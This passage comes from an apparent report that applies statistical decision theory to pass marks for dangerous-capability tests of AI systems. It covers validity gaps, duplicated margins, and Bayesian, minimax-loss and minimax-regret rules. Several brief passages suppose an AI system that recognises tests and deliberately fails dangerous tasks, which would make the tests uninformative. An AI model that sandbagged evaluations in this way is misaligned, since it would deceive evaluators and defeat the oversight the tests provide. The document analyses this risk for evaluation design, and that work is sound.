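Suppose a task on the complete test costs ten times as much as one on the cheap test, which leaves out 20% of the work. At a budget of 234 times the cost of a cheap task, 23 complete tasks are about as good as 234 cheap ones. At any larger budget, the complete test is better than the cheap one. Combining the tests is better than using either alone. By the formula for pooled data, 14 cheap tasks and 22 complete ones would cost the same as 234 cheap tasks and reduce the worst error from 10.3 points to 8.8.

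For a pass-or-fail decision, the incomplete test is much worse than this comparison suggests. If it leaves out 20% of the work, a system that fails every task on the test could still have a real success rate of 20%, because it might succeed at all the work left out. No score on this test could therefore show that the system is below the danger level, whereas a complete test with 23 tasks could show this if the system solved no more than one.

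The value of a better test depends on how the evaluator measures precision. *Measuring Precision of Statistical Inference on Partially Identified Parameters* (Tetenov, 2009) compares several measures of precision for a quantity with a known standard error and a range of known width. In the running example, the standard error is 3.2 points and half the width is 9 points.

If the goal is a short 95% interval around the whole range, taking one point off the standard error always helps as much as taking 1.96 points off the half-width. If the goal is a small mean squared error, it helps only as much as taking 0.36 points off the half-width in the example, because the larger of the two errors dominates the sum of their squares. If the goal is to choose between two actions with the smallest maximum regret, reducing the standard error below about 0.8 times the half-width doesn't help at all. That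 limit is 7.2 points in the example, which an evaluator would reach with only 21 tasks.

To understand the last result, suppose the evaluator knew that the test rate was exactly 14%. The real rate would then be between 11% and 29%, up to 9 points on either side of the danger level. Either decision could still be wrong by up to 9 points, even with no uncertainty about the test rate. Tetenov assumes that a mistake gets worse in proportion to the distance from the threshold, equally in both directions. The figure of 0.8 would change for an evaluator who thought missing a danger was much worse than a false alarm.

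We can reach a similar answer from the pass mark without measuring regret. If new tasks showed that the system succeeds at no more than 30% of the work that the old test leaves out, the largest gap would fall from 15 points to about 8. The pass mark for 100 tasks would then rise from 1 to 6, or 6%, whereas it could never exceed 5% no matter how many tasks of the old kind were used.

Averaging many weak tests is no substitute for a better one. In Roll Call's *We should stop asking too much of polling data* (2022), Dominitz and Manski criticise the belief that averaging election polls fixes their faults, and note that an average may be less accurate than one high-quality poll. Kaur argues that if an AI system can recognise tests and adopts one strategy for everything it takes to be a test, all the tests together can reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does. Different tests would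 help only if the system failed to recognise some of them.

### Margins counted twice and margins hidden

It is easy to subtract a margin twice for the same uncertainty, especially when different people set the danger level, run the test and make the decision. Kiwa, a testing company, avoids this with a rule that a further guard band is unnecessary if a standard test method already includes one in its limit.

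In the running example, suppose the people who wrote the policy believed that real harm begins at a success rate of 27%, but lowered the danger level to 20% because they expected evaluators to miss 7 points through weak elicitation. An evaluator who subtracts the full 15 points from 20%, including 7 for elicitation, allows for weak elicitation twice. Subtracting the 15 points from 27% would raise the limit on the test rate from 5% to 12%, and the pass mark from 1 to 6. The same mistake can happen after a retest. If stronger elicitation raises the score to 19%, only 8 points of the gap remain, so the top of the range is still 27%. Adding all 15 points again would put it at 34%.

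Covering the same doubt with two margins is overcautious and puts strict safeguards on systems that don't need them. It also makes a pass mark hard to defend, since a developer who finds one duplicated margin has reason to question the others. A simple precaution is to list each margin with the doubt it covers, including any margin a regulator requires, such as the safety margin in the European Union's code of practice.

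An evaluator who doubts the test but has no figure for the gap may make the opposite mistake of leaving the gap out and asking for 99% confidence instead of the usual 95%. On the 100-task test, this lowers the pass mark from 13 to 10. But the extra margin is a multiple of the standard error, so it shrinks as the test grows, while the gap stays the same. With 10,000 tasks, the pass mark at 99% confidence would be about 19%, leaving less than one percentage point for everything that could be wrong with the test. To lower the pass mark from 13 to 1 on the 100-task test through confidence alone, the evaluator would have to set the allowed error rate at about five in a billion.

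A high confidence level does not protect against a wrong assumption. In a simulation by Armstrong, a treatment has no effect, but a researcher fits straight lines to data that follow a curve and estimates an effect of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096. The estimate is about four standard errors from the true effect of zero and would pass a test at the 99.9% level.

Raising the confidence level to account for the gap also misdirects resources. Tetenov points out that if evaluators judge a test by the length of its confidence interval, a higher confidence level makes reducing sampling error look more valuable relative to narrowing the range. An evaluator who asks for 99% confidence because the test may be invalid will therefore seem to need more tasks, even though the doubt was about what the tasks measure. It is better to state even a rough guess at the gap as a number of points, so that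 other people can dispute it.

### Bounds that seem too wide to use

One objection is that companies and agencies can't make decisions with ranges this wide. If 2 successes are enough to prevent a pass but 30 aren't enough to prove danger, the test will usually be inconclusive, and developers may well decide that it isn't worth running.

Wide bounds can still settle a decision, because it depends only on whether they include the danger level. The 18-point range in the example is narrow enough to clear a system that solves one task in 100 and to show that a system that solves 40 is dangerous. For the scores in between, narrowing the range would require a stronger assumption or better evidence.

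Evaluators who can't agree on the size of the gap can still report how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Armstrong recommends giving results for several degrees of misspecification, and statisticians use the related idea of a breakdown point, the degree at which a method stops giving a useful bound. For a pass mark, the breakdown gap is the danger level minus the upper limit for the test rate:

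| Successes in 100 tasks | One-sided 95% upper limit | Largest gap at which the system still passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 17.0 points |
| 1 | 4.7% | 15.3 points |
| 5 | 10.2% | 9.8 points |
| 12 | 18.7% | 1.3 points |

A reader who thinks the gap is at most 10 points would clear a system with one success and come close to clearing one with five. Nobody who takes the usual problems with elicitation seriously would clear a system with twelve successes. With the table, people who have different views of the test can use the same result and see which of their disagreements affect whether a system is cleared.

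Sometimes the data contain information the evaluator hasn't used. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study language models that classify items when nobody knows the right labels, a situation much like automated grading. If the models' errors can take any form, the true share of positive cases could be anything from 0% to 100%, however often the models answer, so getting any bound requires some restriction on the errors. When several models answer repeated versions of the same question, the useful information is which models agree across prompts, and only counting votes discards it.

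For some dangers the objection is correct. If strict safeguards were necessary at a real success rate of 5%, no system could pass a test with a possible gap of 15 points, and neither reporting breakdown gaps nor adding tasks would change that. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, argue that researchers should judge a prediction method across all the populations it might have to predict, instead of on held-out parts of the data set it learned from. For a capability test, that means getting evidence from conditions closer to real use. In the laboratory trial with novices, the upper limit for the AI group's success rate was 12.8%. If the danger level were 20%, the trial could tolerate a gap of about 7 points between its result and real use, compared with 1.3 points for the invented test, even though the trial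 had fewer participants than the test had tasks.

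## Choosing between average-case, worst-case and regret rules

The pass mark of 1 in 100 depends on two choices that the data cannot determine. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous system, and guards against the full 15-point gap instead of a typical one. Neither choice is based on how bad a mistake would be. Statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950, starts from the consequences of mistakes.

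### Wald's framework

The evaluator first lists the available actions (here, ordinary or strict safeguards) and the possible states. In the running example, a state consists of a test rate and a validity gap, which add up to the real rate. The evaluator then assigns a loss to each action in each state. Suppose strict safeguards always have a loss of 1, because they are expensive and turn away legitimate users. Ordinary safeguards have a loss of 0 if the real rate is below the danger level of 20%, and 10 otherwise. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios between losses matter.

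Wald evaluated rules, not single decisions. A rule assigns an action to every result the test might produce, and the evaluator settles on it before seeing the data. A pass mark is a rule of this kind. To judge one, the evaluator averages its loss over repeated tests in a given state:

expected loss in a state = sum over all scores of (probability of the score in that state × loss from the action chosen at that score).

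The pass mark of 13 allows only for sampling error. If there is no gap, a system with a real rate of exactly 20% passes 4.7% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.047 × 10 + 0.953 × 1 = 1.42. If the gap is 15 points, the system's test rate is only 5%, so it passes almost every time and the expected loss is nearly 10. The expected loss would still be nearly 10 on a test with 10,000 tasks and a pass mark of 1,933.

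Sampling error enters through the average over scores, and the evaluator can reduce it by adding tasks. Model uncertainty enters through the list of states, which does not get shorter when the evaluator adds more tasks of the same kind. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) describes the calculation for minimax regret, a successor to Wald's rule, as first averaging over samples within each state and then looking for the worst state.

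Wald recommended discarding any rule that does no better than some other rule in every state and worse in at least one. This criterion eliminates no rules here, so the evaluator needs another way to choose. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that every rule survives when data are normally distributed and leave open which action is better. If the same test rate could belong to a safe system or a dangerous one, a rule that imposes strict safeguards more often does better if the system is dangerous and worse if it is safe. The same reasoning applies to the 100-task test, so even the rule "clear the system if its score is an odd number" survives.

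### State space and model space

Few evaluators list states. More often they practise what Manski calls as-if optimisation, which means adopting a model, using it to estimate the unknown quantity, and choosing the action that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. If the score is 12%, for example, they choose ordinary safeguards because 12% is below 20%. Applying this rule to every possible score gives a pass mark of 19.

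The states that a model allows make up its model space, which may be much smaller than the state space. An evaluator who assumes that the test rate equals the real rate has a model space containing only states with no gap. As-if optimisation can look very good in those states. With no gap, the as-if rule wrongly clears a system whose real rate is 25% about 10% of the time with 100 tasks and almost never with 1,000. With a 15-point gap, it clears the same system 99.8% of the time with 100 tasks and practically always with 1,000. Econometricians often defend as-if optimisation by proving that estimates converge on the truth in large samples, but those proofs assume that the model is correct.

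Manski's central point is that a decision rule has to be judged over the whole state space, however it was derived. A false model is still useful if the decisions people make with it turn out acceptably well in every state they consider possible. The same model may be useful for one decision and harmful for another.

Manski illustrates this with data on young offenders in Utah. Judges had confined 11% of them, and 23% of those confined committed no new offence within two years. Of the 89% who were not confined, 41% committed none. Suppose a policymaker has to choose between confining everyone and confining no one. If judges had chosen sentences at random, the comparison of 41% with 23% would be fair and confining no one would be better. But judges presumably did not, and nobody observed how the offenders would have behaved under the other sentence. If anything is possible, the largest shortfall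 from confining everyone is

(0.89 × 0.41 + 0.11 × 1) − (0.11 × 0.23 + 0.89 × 0) = 0.45.

This is the case where all the confined offenders would have stayed out of trouble if left free, and all the others would have reoffended if confined. The corresponding figure for confining no one is 0.55, so the choice reverses. Because judges had confined so few offenders, the data provide little evidence about what confinement would do to the rest, and it might do a lot of good. This does not justify confining everyone, since both figures are very large and any solid evidence about the effects of confinement could change their order. But it shows that a convenient assumption can determine the choice. In Manski's analysis, the as-if choice does minimise the largest shortfall when judges have used both sentences about equally often, or when the success rates are far enough apart.

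Someone still has to specify the state space. Economists who study "robust" decisions often start with a convenient model and add the states close to it, which in the running example might mean allowing a gap of 2 points either way. Manski objects that such a neighbourhood may not contain the truth. The 15 points in the example came from evidence about elicitation and missing tasks, not from closeness to zero. Even a carefully specified state space covers only what Manski calls "known unknowns", so it leaves out any way the test could fail that nobody has thought of.

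As-if optimisation used to be easy to justify because the alternatives were hard to calculate. The economist Trygve Haavelmo recommended Wald's approach to prediction in 1944, then turned to something simpler because of the "heavy algebra". A computer now takes seconds to calculate a pass mark's expected loss over a fine grid of test rates and gaps.

### The three rules

Write L(a, s) for the loss from action a in state s, and π(s) for the probability of that state. The main rules for choosing an action are:

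- Bayes: minimise the sum over s of π(s) × L(a, s).
- Minimax loss: minimise the largest L(a, s) over all s.
- Minimax regret: minimise the largest value of L(a, s) − L*(s) over all s, where L*(s) is the smallest loss that any action could achieve in state s.

When the evaluator chooses a rule for using data, expected loss replaces L(a, s). Economists usually work with welfare instead of loss and call minimax loss "maximin".

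The table applies these formulas to a decision made without further data. "Below" means the real rate is below the danger level of 20%, and "above" means it is 20% or higher.

| Action | Loss if below | Loss if above | Largest loss | Regret if below | Regret if above | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Strict safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
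| 10% of use under ordinary, 90% under strict | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A Bayesian evaluator who gives "above" a probability p compares an average loss of 10p with a certain loss of 1, and chooses ordinary safeguards if p is under 10%. Doctors face the same calculation when they choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. For that choice, Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives a formula that in this setting becomes

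break-even probability = cost of needless strictness ÷ (cost of needless strictness + extra loss from a missed danger) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%.

The hard part is finding p. An evaluator who knew that the test rate was 12% would still need the probability that the gap is 8 points or more, which would make the system dangerous. Treating every gap from −3 to +15 as equally likely gives p = 7/18, or 39%, which would require strict safeguards. To justify ordinary safeguards, the evaluator would have to believe that p is below 10%. Running the same test again would not settle a disagreement about p. Manski notes that Bayesians have no agreed default starting distribution for such cases, and quotes the Bayesian James Berger's warning that an analysis with an inappropriate one can be "terrible in a practical sense".

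An evaluator who uses minimax loss needs no probabilities and always chooses strict safeguards here, because their largest possible loss is 1, compared with 10 for ordinary safeguards. The choice would be the same if the loss from a missed danger were only 1.01. Minimax regret also leads to strict safeguards when the choice is all or nothing, because their largest regret is 1, compared with 9 for ordinary safeguards. But if the loss from a missed danger were 1.5, the largest regret would be 0.5 for ordinary safeguards and 1 for strict ones, so the evaluator would choose ordinary ones. With these losses, minimax loss favours strict safeguards whenever a missed danger causes a larger loss than they do, while minimax regret requires that loss to be more than twice as large.

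Manski prefers regret because it measures the extra loss that can result from not knowing the true state. Unavoidable losses don't count against an action. For example, using strict safeguards when the system is dangerous leads to a loss of 1 but no regret, since no available action would have led to a smaller loss.

### Dividing the release

The compromise in the last row of the table has the smallest maximum regret, which may be surprising. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, explains the idea with an invented disease called x-pox. Everyone catches it, and it is always fatal without treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either the whole population or nobody. Giving each treatment to half the population will certainly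 save half. Manski thinks a reasonable person could argue for either policy.

In the release decision, let x be the share of use under ordinary safeguards. If the system is below the danger level, the regret is 1 − x, because the rest of the use is under needlessly strict safeguards. If it is above, the regret is 9x. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at x = 10%. This share equals the Bayesian break-even probability, because both depend only on the losses from the two errors.

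Neither of the other rules favours a division. A Bayesian's average loss is linear in x, so the best choice is one extreme or the other, unless p is exactly 10%, in which case every division is equally good. Under minimax loss, moving any use to ordinary safeguards raises the worst-case loss.

Dividing reduces the largest regret only from 1 to 0.9, but it raises the loss from 1 to 1.9 if the system is dangerous. Anyone who thinks the probability of danger is above 10% should expect dividing to increase the loss.

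The argument also relies on the assumption, made in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski 2005), that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. This assumption suits medicine much better than AI. A patient who gets the wrong x-pox treatment doesn't endanger the neighbours, but the user of a dangerous AI system might harm millions of people who never used it, and strict safeguards on everyone else's access would not protect them.

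To see what difference this makes, let h be the share of the total possible harm that comes from the part of the release under ordinary safeguards. If the system is above the danger level,

loss = 10h + (1 − x).

The two regrets are now equal when h, rather than x, is 10%. The developer should therefore limit use under ordinary safeguards to an amount that carries 10% of the harm. If harm is proportional to use, that amount is 10% of use.

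Suppose instead that the danger is a single catastrophe that any one of many users could cause independently, and that releasing the system to all of them under ordinary safeguards would make it 99% likely. Releasing it to a random tenth would still make it 37% likely. The best share falls to 2.3%, and the largest regret falls only to 0.98, which would hardly justify running two versions. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity*, shows that minimax regret still leads to some division in a large class of nonlinear problems, but the division may be too small to matter.

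Attackers can also choose which version to use. If all of them used the less protected tenth, h would be 100% and the loss would be 10.9, which is worse than releasing the system to everyone under ordinary safeguards, because the developer would bear the full harm plus the burden of strict safeguards on the other 90%. No split, however small the less protected share, would then be better than strict safeguards for all.

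A developer who can choose which users get ordinary safeguards has a better case for dividing use. If vetted customers carried a fifth of the average risk, half of all use could go under ordinary safeguards, with a largest regret of 0.5. This depends on the vetting being as good as the developer believes, so the state space should also include vetting quality.

Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes exceptions for large fixed costs and for moral objections, such as to treating similar people differently. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, adds that when people arrive in successive groups, dividing also lets the planner learn from the first group before treating the next. For an AI developer, a small early release would produce data from real use, which could narrow the validity gap. This would help only if the developer could withdraw the system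 and the harm showed up early and on a small scale. A rare catastrophe would probably not appear in the data until it was too late.

### What a 5% error rate assumes

A conventional significance test controls the probability of one kind of error and ignores the size of the resulting loss. When there are only two actions,

regret in a state = probability of choosing the worse action × extra loss from choosing it.

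Manski and Tetenov used this formula to compare two rules for choosing a medical treatment after a trial with 145 patients in each group. The conventional rule is to adopt the new treatment only if it is significantly better in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The alternative is to adopt whichever treatment had the higher success rate. The largest regret was 0.05 under the first rule and 0.01 under the second.

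A normal approximation with success rates near 50% shows where these figures come from. The test does worst when the new treatment is better by about 8.5 percentage points. It then fails to reach significance 58% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.58 × 0.085, or about 0.05. The simple comparison does worst when the difference is about 4.4 points. It then picks the worse treatment 23% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.23 × 0.044, or about 0.01. Both rules make more errors when the difference is smaller, but each error then lowers the success rate by less.

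Manski and Tetenov treated both errors as equally bad, and their trial had no validity gap, so their result does not show that a developer should clear every system that scores below 20%. In capability testing, missing a danger is usually much worse than a false alarm, so an asymmetric test makes sense, though this doesn't settle how asymmetric it should be.

The costs in the table give an answer if there is no gap. A system just below the danger level and one just above it have practically the same chance of passing, q. The regret is 1 − q for the system just below and 9q for the one just above, and these are equal when q is 10%. More generally,

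balanced error rate = cost of strict safeguards ÷ cost of a missed danger.

The costs in the table therefore justify an error rate of 10%, which makes the pass mark 14 instead of 13. An error rate of 5% would be justified if a missed danger cost 20 times as much as strict safeguards, though few people who use the 5% level have that ratio in mind. A ratio of 100 would justify 1%, and a ratio of 1,000 would justify 0.1%, for a pass mark of 8. If the evaluator also applied the 0.1% rate to the hardest case under a 15-point gap, no score on the 100-task test could pass, because a system with a test rate of 5% would fail every task 0.6% of the time, more often than the 0.1% allowed.

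Researchers' choices sometimes imply how much regret they would accept. Manski describes a melanoma trial that compared surgery to remove lymph nodes with observation. Its investigators considered a difference of 5 percentage points in survival clinically meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. The trial enrolled 1,939 patients, but Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 would have been enough to keep regret that low, under their assumptions about how much the surgery's main side effect reduces welfare.

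Another mistake is to treat a result that isn't significant as evidence of no effect. In an early COVID-19 trial that Manski discusses, 19 of 99 patients who received a drug combination died within 28 days, compared with 25 of 100 who received standard care. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 17.3 points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more, and the investigators concluded that "no benefit was observed". But zero was only one of the values in that interval, and the trial gave no special reason to choose it. If evaluators read the null result of the laboratory trial with novices in the same way, they could miss a danger instead of a benefit.

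Evaluators can often also postpone the decision. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) includes this option in a minimax-regret calculation. Clear results lead to an immediate decision, and results in between lead to a follow-up study if it doesn't cost too much. The cut-off for "clear" depends on the cost and precision of the new study, not on a fixed significance level. The paper applies the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout for each. If a follow-up study cost $500,000, only three programmes would warrant one.

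This is a sensible way to handle an inconclusive score, but Epanomeritakis and Viviano assume that both studies give unbiased estimates of the quantity that matters. A second run of the same capability test would have the same validity gap as the first, so the calculation would overstate the second run's value. The method would be better suited to a follow-up study in realistic conditions.

### Savage's objection: ignoring the data

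In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage called minimax loss "ultrapessimistic" and complained that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" would change the decision. The running example is such a case. Always imposing strict safeguards has an expected loss of 1 in every state. Suppose an evaluator instead relaxes them only for a system that fails all of 10,000 tasks. A dangerous system with a test rate of 5% could fail them all by luck, though the probability has more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. This rule's worst expected loss is therefore slightly more than 1, so an evaluator who follows minimax loss must reject it, even though it would avoid nearly all the loss from imposing strict safeguards on a harmless system. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in their general class of problems, too, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is optimal under this criterion.

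Manski agrees with Savage and gives this as a practical reason to use regret instead. In ordinary randomised trials, minimax regret leads to choosing the treatment with the better average result, or to a rule close to that, so the choice depends on the data.

The objection also applies to regret when the validity gap is wide and the loss jumps at the danger level. In the running example, a system with any test rate from 5% to just under 23% could be safe or dangerous. To keep the largest regret at 0.9, the average share of use under ordinary safeguards must be exactly 10% at each of those test rates. The only rule that achieves this puts 10% of use under ordinary safeguards whatever the score, even if it is 0 or 100.

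Part of the problem is that the loss jumps from 0 to 10, which makes a true rate of 20% as bad as one of 90%. Montiel Olea and colleagues study losses that grow in proportion to the distance from the threshold. When the range that would remain even with unlimited data is wide enough, they find infinitely many minimax-regret rules, all of which divide or randomise the decision for at least some data. These rules can lead to different policies from the same results, so minimax regret alone does not determine the policy. They recommend the rule that randomises least. In their main example, that rule randomises only when the estimated range includes both values that favour the policy and values that count against it.

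A more practical remedy is to use the data to rule out some states before applying the criterion. If a system solves none of 100 tasks, the upper limit for its test rate is 3%, and adding a gap of 15 points raises the limit for its real rate to 18%. The "above" column of the table can then be ignored, and ordinary safeguards are the obvious choice. The pass mark of 1 works this way. Manski warns that Wald's theory does not justify discarding states outside a confidence interval, so an evaluator who does this should check the resulting rule over the full state space.

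The pass mark of 1 does fairly well on that check. Its expected loss for a dangerous system is at most 1 + 9 × 0.037 = 1.33, compared with 1 for always imposing strict safeguards. For a harmless system with a test rate of 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.09 instead of 1. The largest regret is still about 1, since a safe system that scores 12% will face strict safeguards. An evaluator who looked only at the worst case would see almost no reason to run the test, even though testing would spare the weakest systems most of the loss from strict safeguards.

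Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, points out that a guarantee about expected regret covers the procedure's average performance over all possible samples, not the recommendation from one sample. The state that determines the guarantee may also be quite implausible. Opocher suggests recalculating the worst case after seeing some data, using only the distributions that remain possible, which would combine minimax and Bayesian thinking.

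### Chernoff's objection: options nobody would choose

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection to minimax regret in 1954. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule selects.

Suppose the developer of the invented system could also publish it for anyone to download, with no safeguards. Publishing would bring a gain of 9 if the system is below the danger level and a loss of 100 if it is above. Its largest regret is 99, so the evaluator would reject it under minimax regret. But the best possible outcome for a safe system is now a gain of 9, which changes the regrets of the other options. The largest regret from strict safeguards rises from 1 to 10, while that from ordinary safeguards stays at 9. In an all-or-nothing choice, the evaluator would switch from strict to ordinary safeguards because of an option that the rule rejects.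 With minimax loss or a Bayesian average, adding the option could not change which of the other two ranked higher.

Chernoff thought that no reasonable criterion should behave this way. Manski replies that Chernoff relied on intuition and gave no further argument. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who held that such principles can't be judged apart from the context of the decision. Manski judges the inconsistency by whether it makes anyone worse off. When only one choice minimizes maximum regret, no alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some, so he sees no sufficient reason to reject the minimax-regret criterion.

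That reply is weaker when there is a validity gap. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that every rule, even an absurd one, may then pass the same test, so passing it is little reason to choose a rule. In practice, a developer who wanted ordinary safeguards could also get them by adding a reckless option to the list. An evaluator who uses minimax regret should therefore fix the list of options before testing and include only actions the developer would be allowed to take.

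## When a worst-case rule over all states is justified

Worst-case rules can ignore good evidence, as Savage complained, but averaging is less reliable when the probabilities are guesses. The case for a worst-case rule is strongest when nobody can give a credible probability of danger, the harm would be severe and irreversible, strict safeguards are affordable, an adversary can seek out the most harmful state, and evidence limits how extreme the states can be. Evaluators rarely face all five conditions at once, and there is a reasonable counterargument to each.

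### When nobody can defend a probability

Wald, in a passage that Manski quotes, thought a minimax solution reasonable when a probability distribution over the states "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that this situation is common when data are missing. They criticise a 1977 proposal by the statistician Donald Rubin that survey researchers put subjective probabilities on the ways non-respondents might differ from respondents. Researchers usually have little credible basis for choosing those probabilities. An evaluator who has never measured a validity gap has similarly little basis for assigning probabilities to it.

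Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, but people who manage risks seldom have anything better, and they still have to use them when doing nothing is one of the options. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials either.

This reply is strong because, with the losses in the table, the evaluator only needs to know whether the probability of danger is above or below the break-even point of 10%. If every defensible estimate is between 20% and 60%, or every one is between 1% and 5%, averaging leads to the same decision whichever estimate the evaluator uses. The lack of a credible probability matters only when defensible estimates fall on both sides of 10%.

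### Why sampling error seldom needs a worst-case rule

Starting probabilities matter much less for sampling error, because test results can outweigh them. Suppose there is no validity gap and the evaluator starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which implies an 80% probability that the system is at or above the danger level of 20%. After 12 successes in 100 tasks, that probability falls to 2.3%. For it to still be 10% after the test, the evaluator would have had to start out about 95% sure that the system was dangerous, with the probability spread evenly within the safe range and within the dangerous one.

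The same results do not correct a bad guess about the gap unless the evaluator has a reason to think the gap is related to the test rate.

A worst-case rule would also handle sampling error badly. A dangerous model could get almost any low score by chance, so no test could rule out danger. It is better to set an error rate by weighing the harm of clearing a dangerous model against the harm of flagging a safe one.

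### Severe harm and affordable safeguards

An evaluator can account for severity in the loss, so severity alone doesn't justify replacing averaging with a worst-case rule. If the loss from missing a danger were 1,000 instead of 10, the break-even probability would fall from 10% to 0.1%. An evaluator who put the probability of danger at 1% would therefore choose strict safeguards even when averaging.

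It is difficult to tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Software reliability researchers Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions. Severe harm strengthens the case for a worst-case rule indirectly, by making the decision depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably. Irreversibility makes these probabilities even harder to estimate, because developers can't learn from a series of catastrophes how often they occur.

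The loss from strict safeguards needs a separate check, because minimax loss favours them whenever that loss is smaller than the loss from a missed danger. If the loss from strict safeguards were 9 instead of 1, minimax would still favour them, but averaging would do so only if the probability of danger were at least 90%. A worst-case rule is much easier to defend when the loss from strict safeguards is small compared with the loss from a missed danger, as it is in the original table.

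### When an adversary can choose the state

Suppose attackers can use an AI system in three ways, with success rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. The average is about 13%, which is below the danger level, but attackers who find the best method will all use it. An evaluator concerned with such attackers should plan for 25%, because the worst case is a good prediction of what they will do.

That argument covers only what the attacker controls, which includes the method but not how far the test underestimated the system. So there is no general reason to treat the validity gap as though an enemy had set it. An AI system that deliberately failed tests would be an exception.

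Probabilities also remain meaningful when there is an adversary. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) note in *Confidence* that some people reject probabilistic measures of security because attackers act intentionally. They compare this with an older belief that software reliability was meaningless because a program that fails on some input will always fail on it. People are still uncertain which inputs will arise. They may be equally uncertain whether attackers will find the best method, although a low probability can quickly become outdated if attackers share what they learn.

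### The most extreme state decides the answer

The main weakness of worst-case rules is that one state can determine the decision. If the invented AI system has a test rate of exactly 12% and the largest gap is 7 points, its real rate is at most 19%. Minimax loss then favours ordinary safeguards. It favours strict ones if the largest gap is 8 points, no matter how likely a gap of that size is.

The problem is worst when the evaluator allows for a state in which the test reveals nothing, such as one where the system recognises every task as a test and fails on purpose. Any score would then be compatible with danger, and minimax loss would require strict safeguards even if the system failed 10,000 tasks. Che, Li and Luo (2026) chose minimax regret in *Learning Against Nature* to avoid this problem. They note that under a worst-case rule for welfare, the worst data source would be completely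 uninformative, so the decision maker would ignore the data.

Minimising maximum regret gives the decision maker a reason to use the data, but it does not remove the problem. Che and colleagues consider someone judging which of two hypotheses is true without knowing how reliable the data are. Each result points to the true hypothesis with a probability between 50%, which makes it useless, and 100%. Regret is the distance (squared, in the simplest version) between the person's belief and the belief of someone who saw the same results and knew how reliable they were. After a single result, the belief with the smallest maximum regret is 75% for the hypothesis that the result favours, halfway between the 50% that would be right if the result were useless and the 100% that would be right if it were perfectly reliable.

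More data reduce the largest regret, but it stays above zero even with infinite data. For large samples, the worst case is a mixture of a useless source and one whose reliability is about

50% + 80% ÷ √n,

where n is the number of results. That is 58% for 100 results and 50.8% for 10,000. As the sample grows, the worst source becomes less informative at just the rate needed to keep the person in doubt.

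The largest regret does not go to zero, but only because a different source is the worst one at each sample size. If the source is fixed and even slightly informative, the same rule eventually finds the truth. Its error shrinks like e^(−C√n), while the error of someone who knew the reliability would shrink at least as fast as e^(−Dn), where C and D are constants. If outside evidence showed that each result was right at least 60% of the time, the largest regret would also go to zero. An evaluator may therefore gain more from showing that a test is at least somewhat informative than from running it again.

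The analysis is too optimistic for capability testing in one respect. Che and colleagues assume that the results are at worst useless and never systematically misleading. A system that failed dangerous tasks on purpose would violate that assumption.

### Who decides which states count

Manski proposes that society decide how good or bad each outcome is and that researchers specify the state space. The state space is subjective but should be credible, and the identified range is meant to give it a partly objective basis. Manski admits that credibility is hard to define, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" and "believable" in terms of each other.

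The division is sensible but hard to maintain. Removing a state can change the decision just as changing the losses can, and the researchers who specify the states for a capability test often work for the company that wants to release the system. Someone outside the company should at least be able to see the list of states and challenge it.

Data alone can't settle the dispute because, as Armstrong explains, in many cases tests can put a lower limit on a model's error but not an upper one. To get an upper limit, researchers have to make a further assumption, for instance that the problems they can't see are no worse than the ones they can. An evaluator who reports the decision for a range of gaps should therefore start the range at the lower limit from the data, which is 7 points if better elicitation has raised the score from 12% to 19%.

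Evaluators can also add and remove states to see what the decision depends on. The table shows the results for a test rate of exactly 12%.

| States | Largest loss, ordinary safeguards | Largest loss, strict safeguards | Choice under minimax loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps from −3 to +15 points | 10 | 1 | Strict |
| The same, without gaps of 8 points or more | 0 | 1 | Ordinary |
| Gaps from −3 to +15, plus a state in which the test reveals nothing | 10 | 1 | Strict, and at any other score too |
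| Gaps from −3 to +15, plus a state in which strict safeguards cause a loss of 12 | 10 | 12 | Ordinary |

The last row might describe a case where strict safeguards stop defenders from using the AI system to find a serious flaw before attackers do. People who favour precaution tend to imagine the worst that could follow from a release, but people who oppose it can also imagine the worst that could follow from a restriction. Minimax loss then selects the policy whose worst imagined outcome is less severe.

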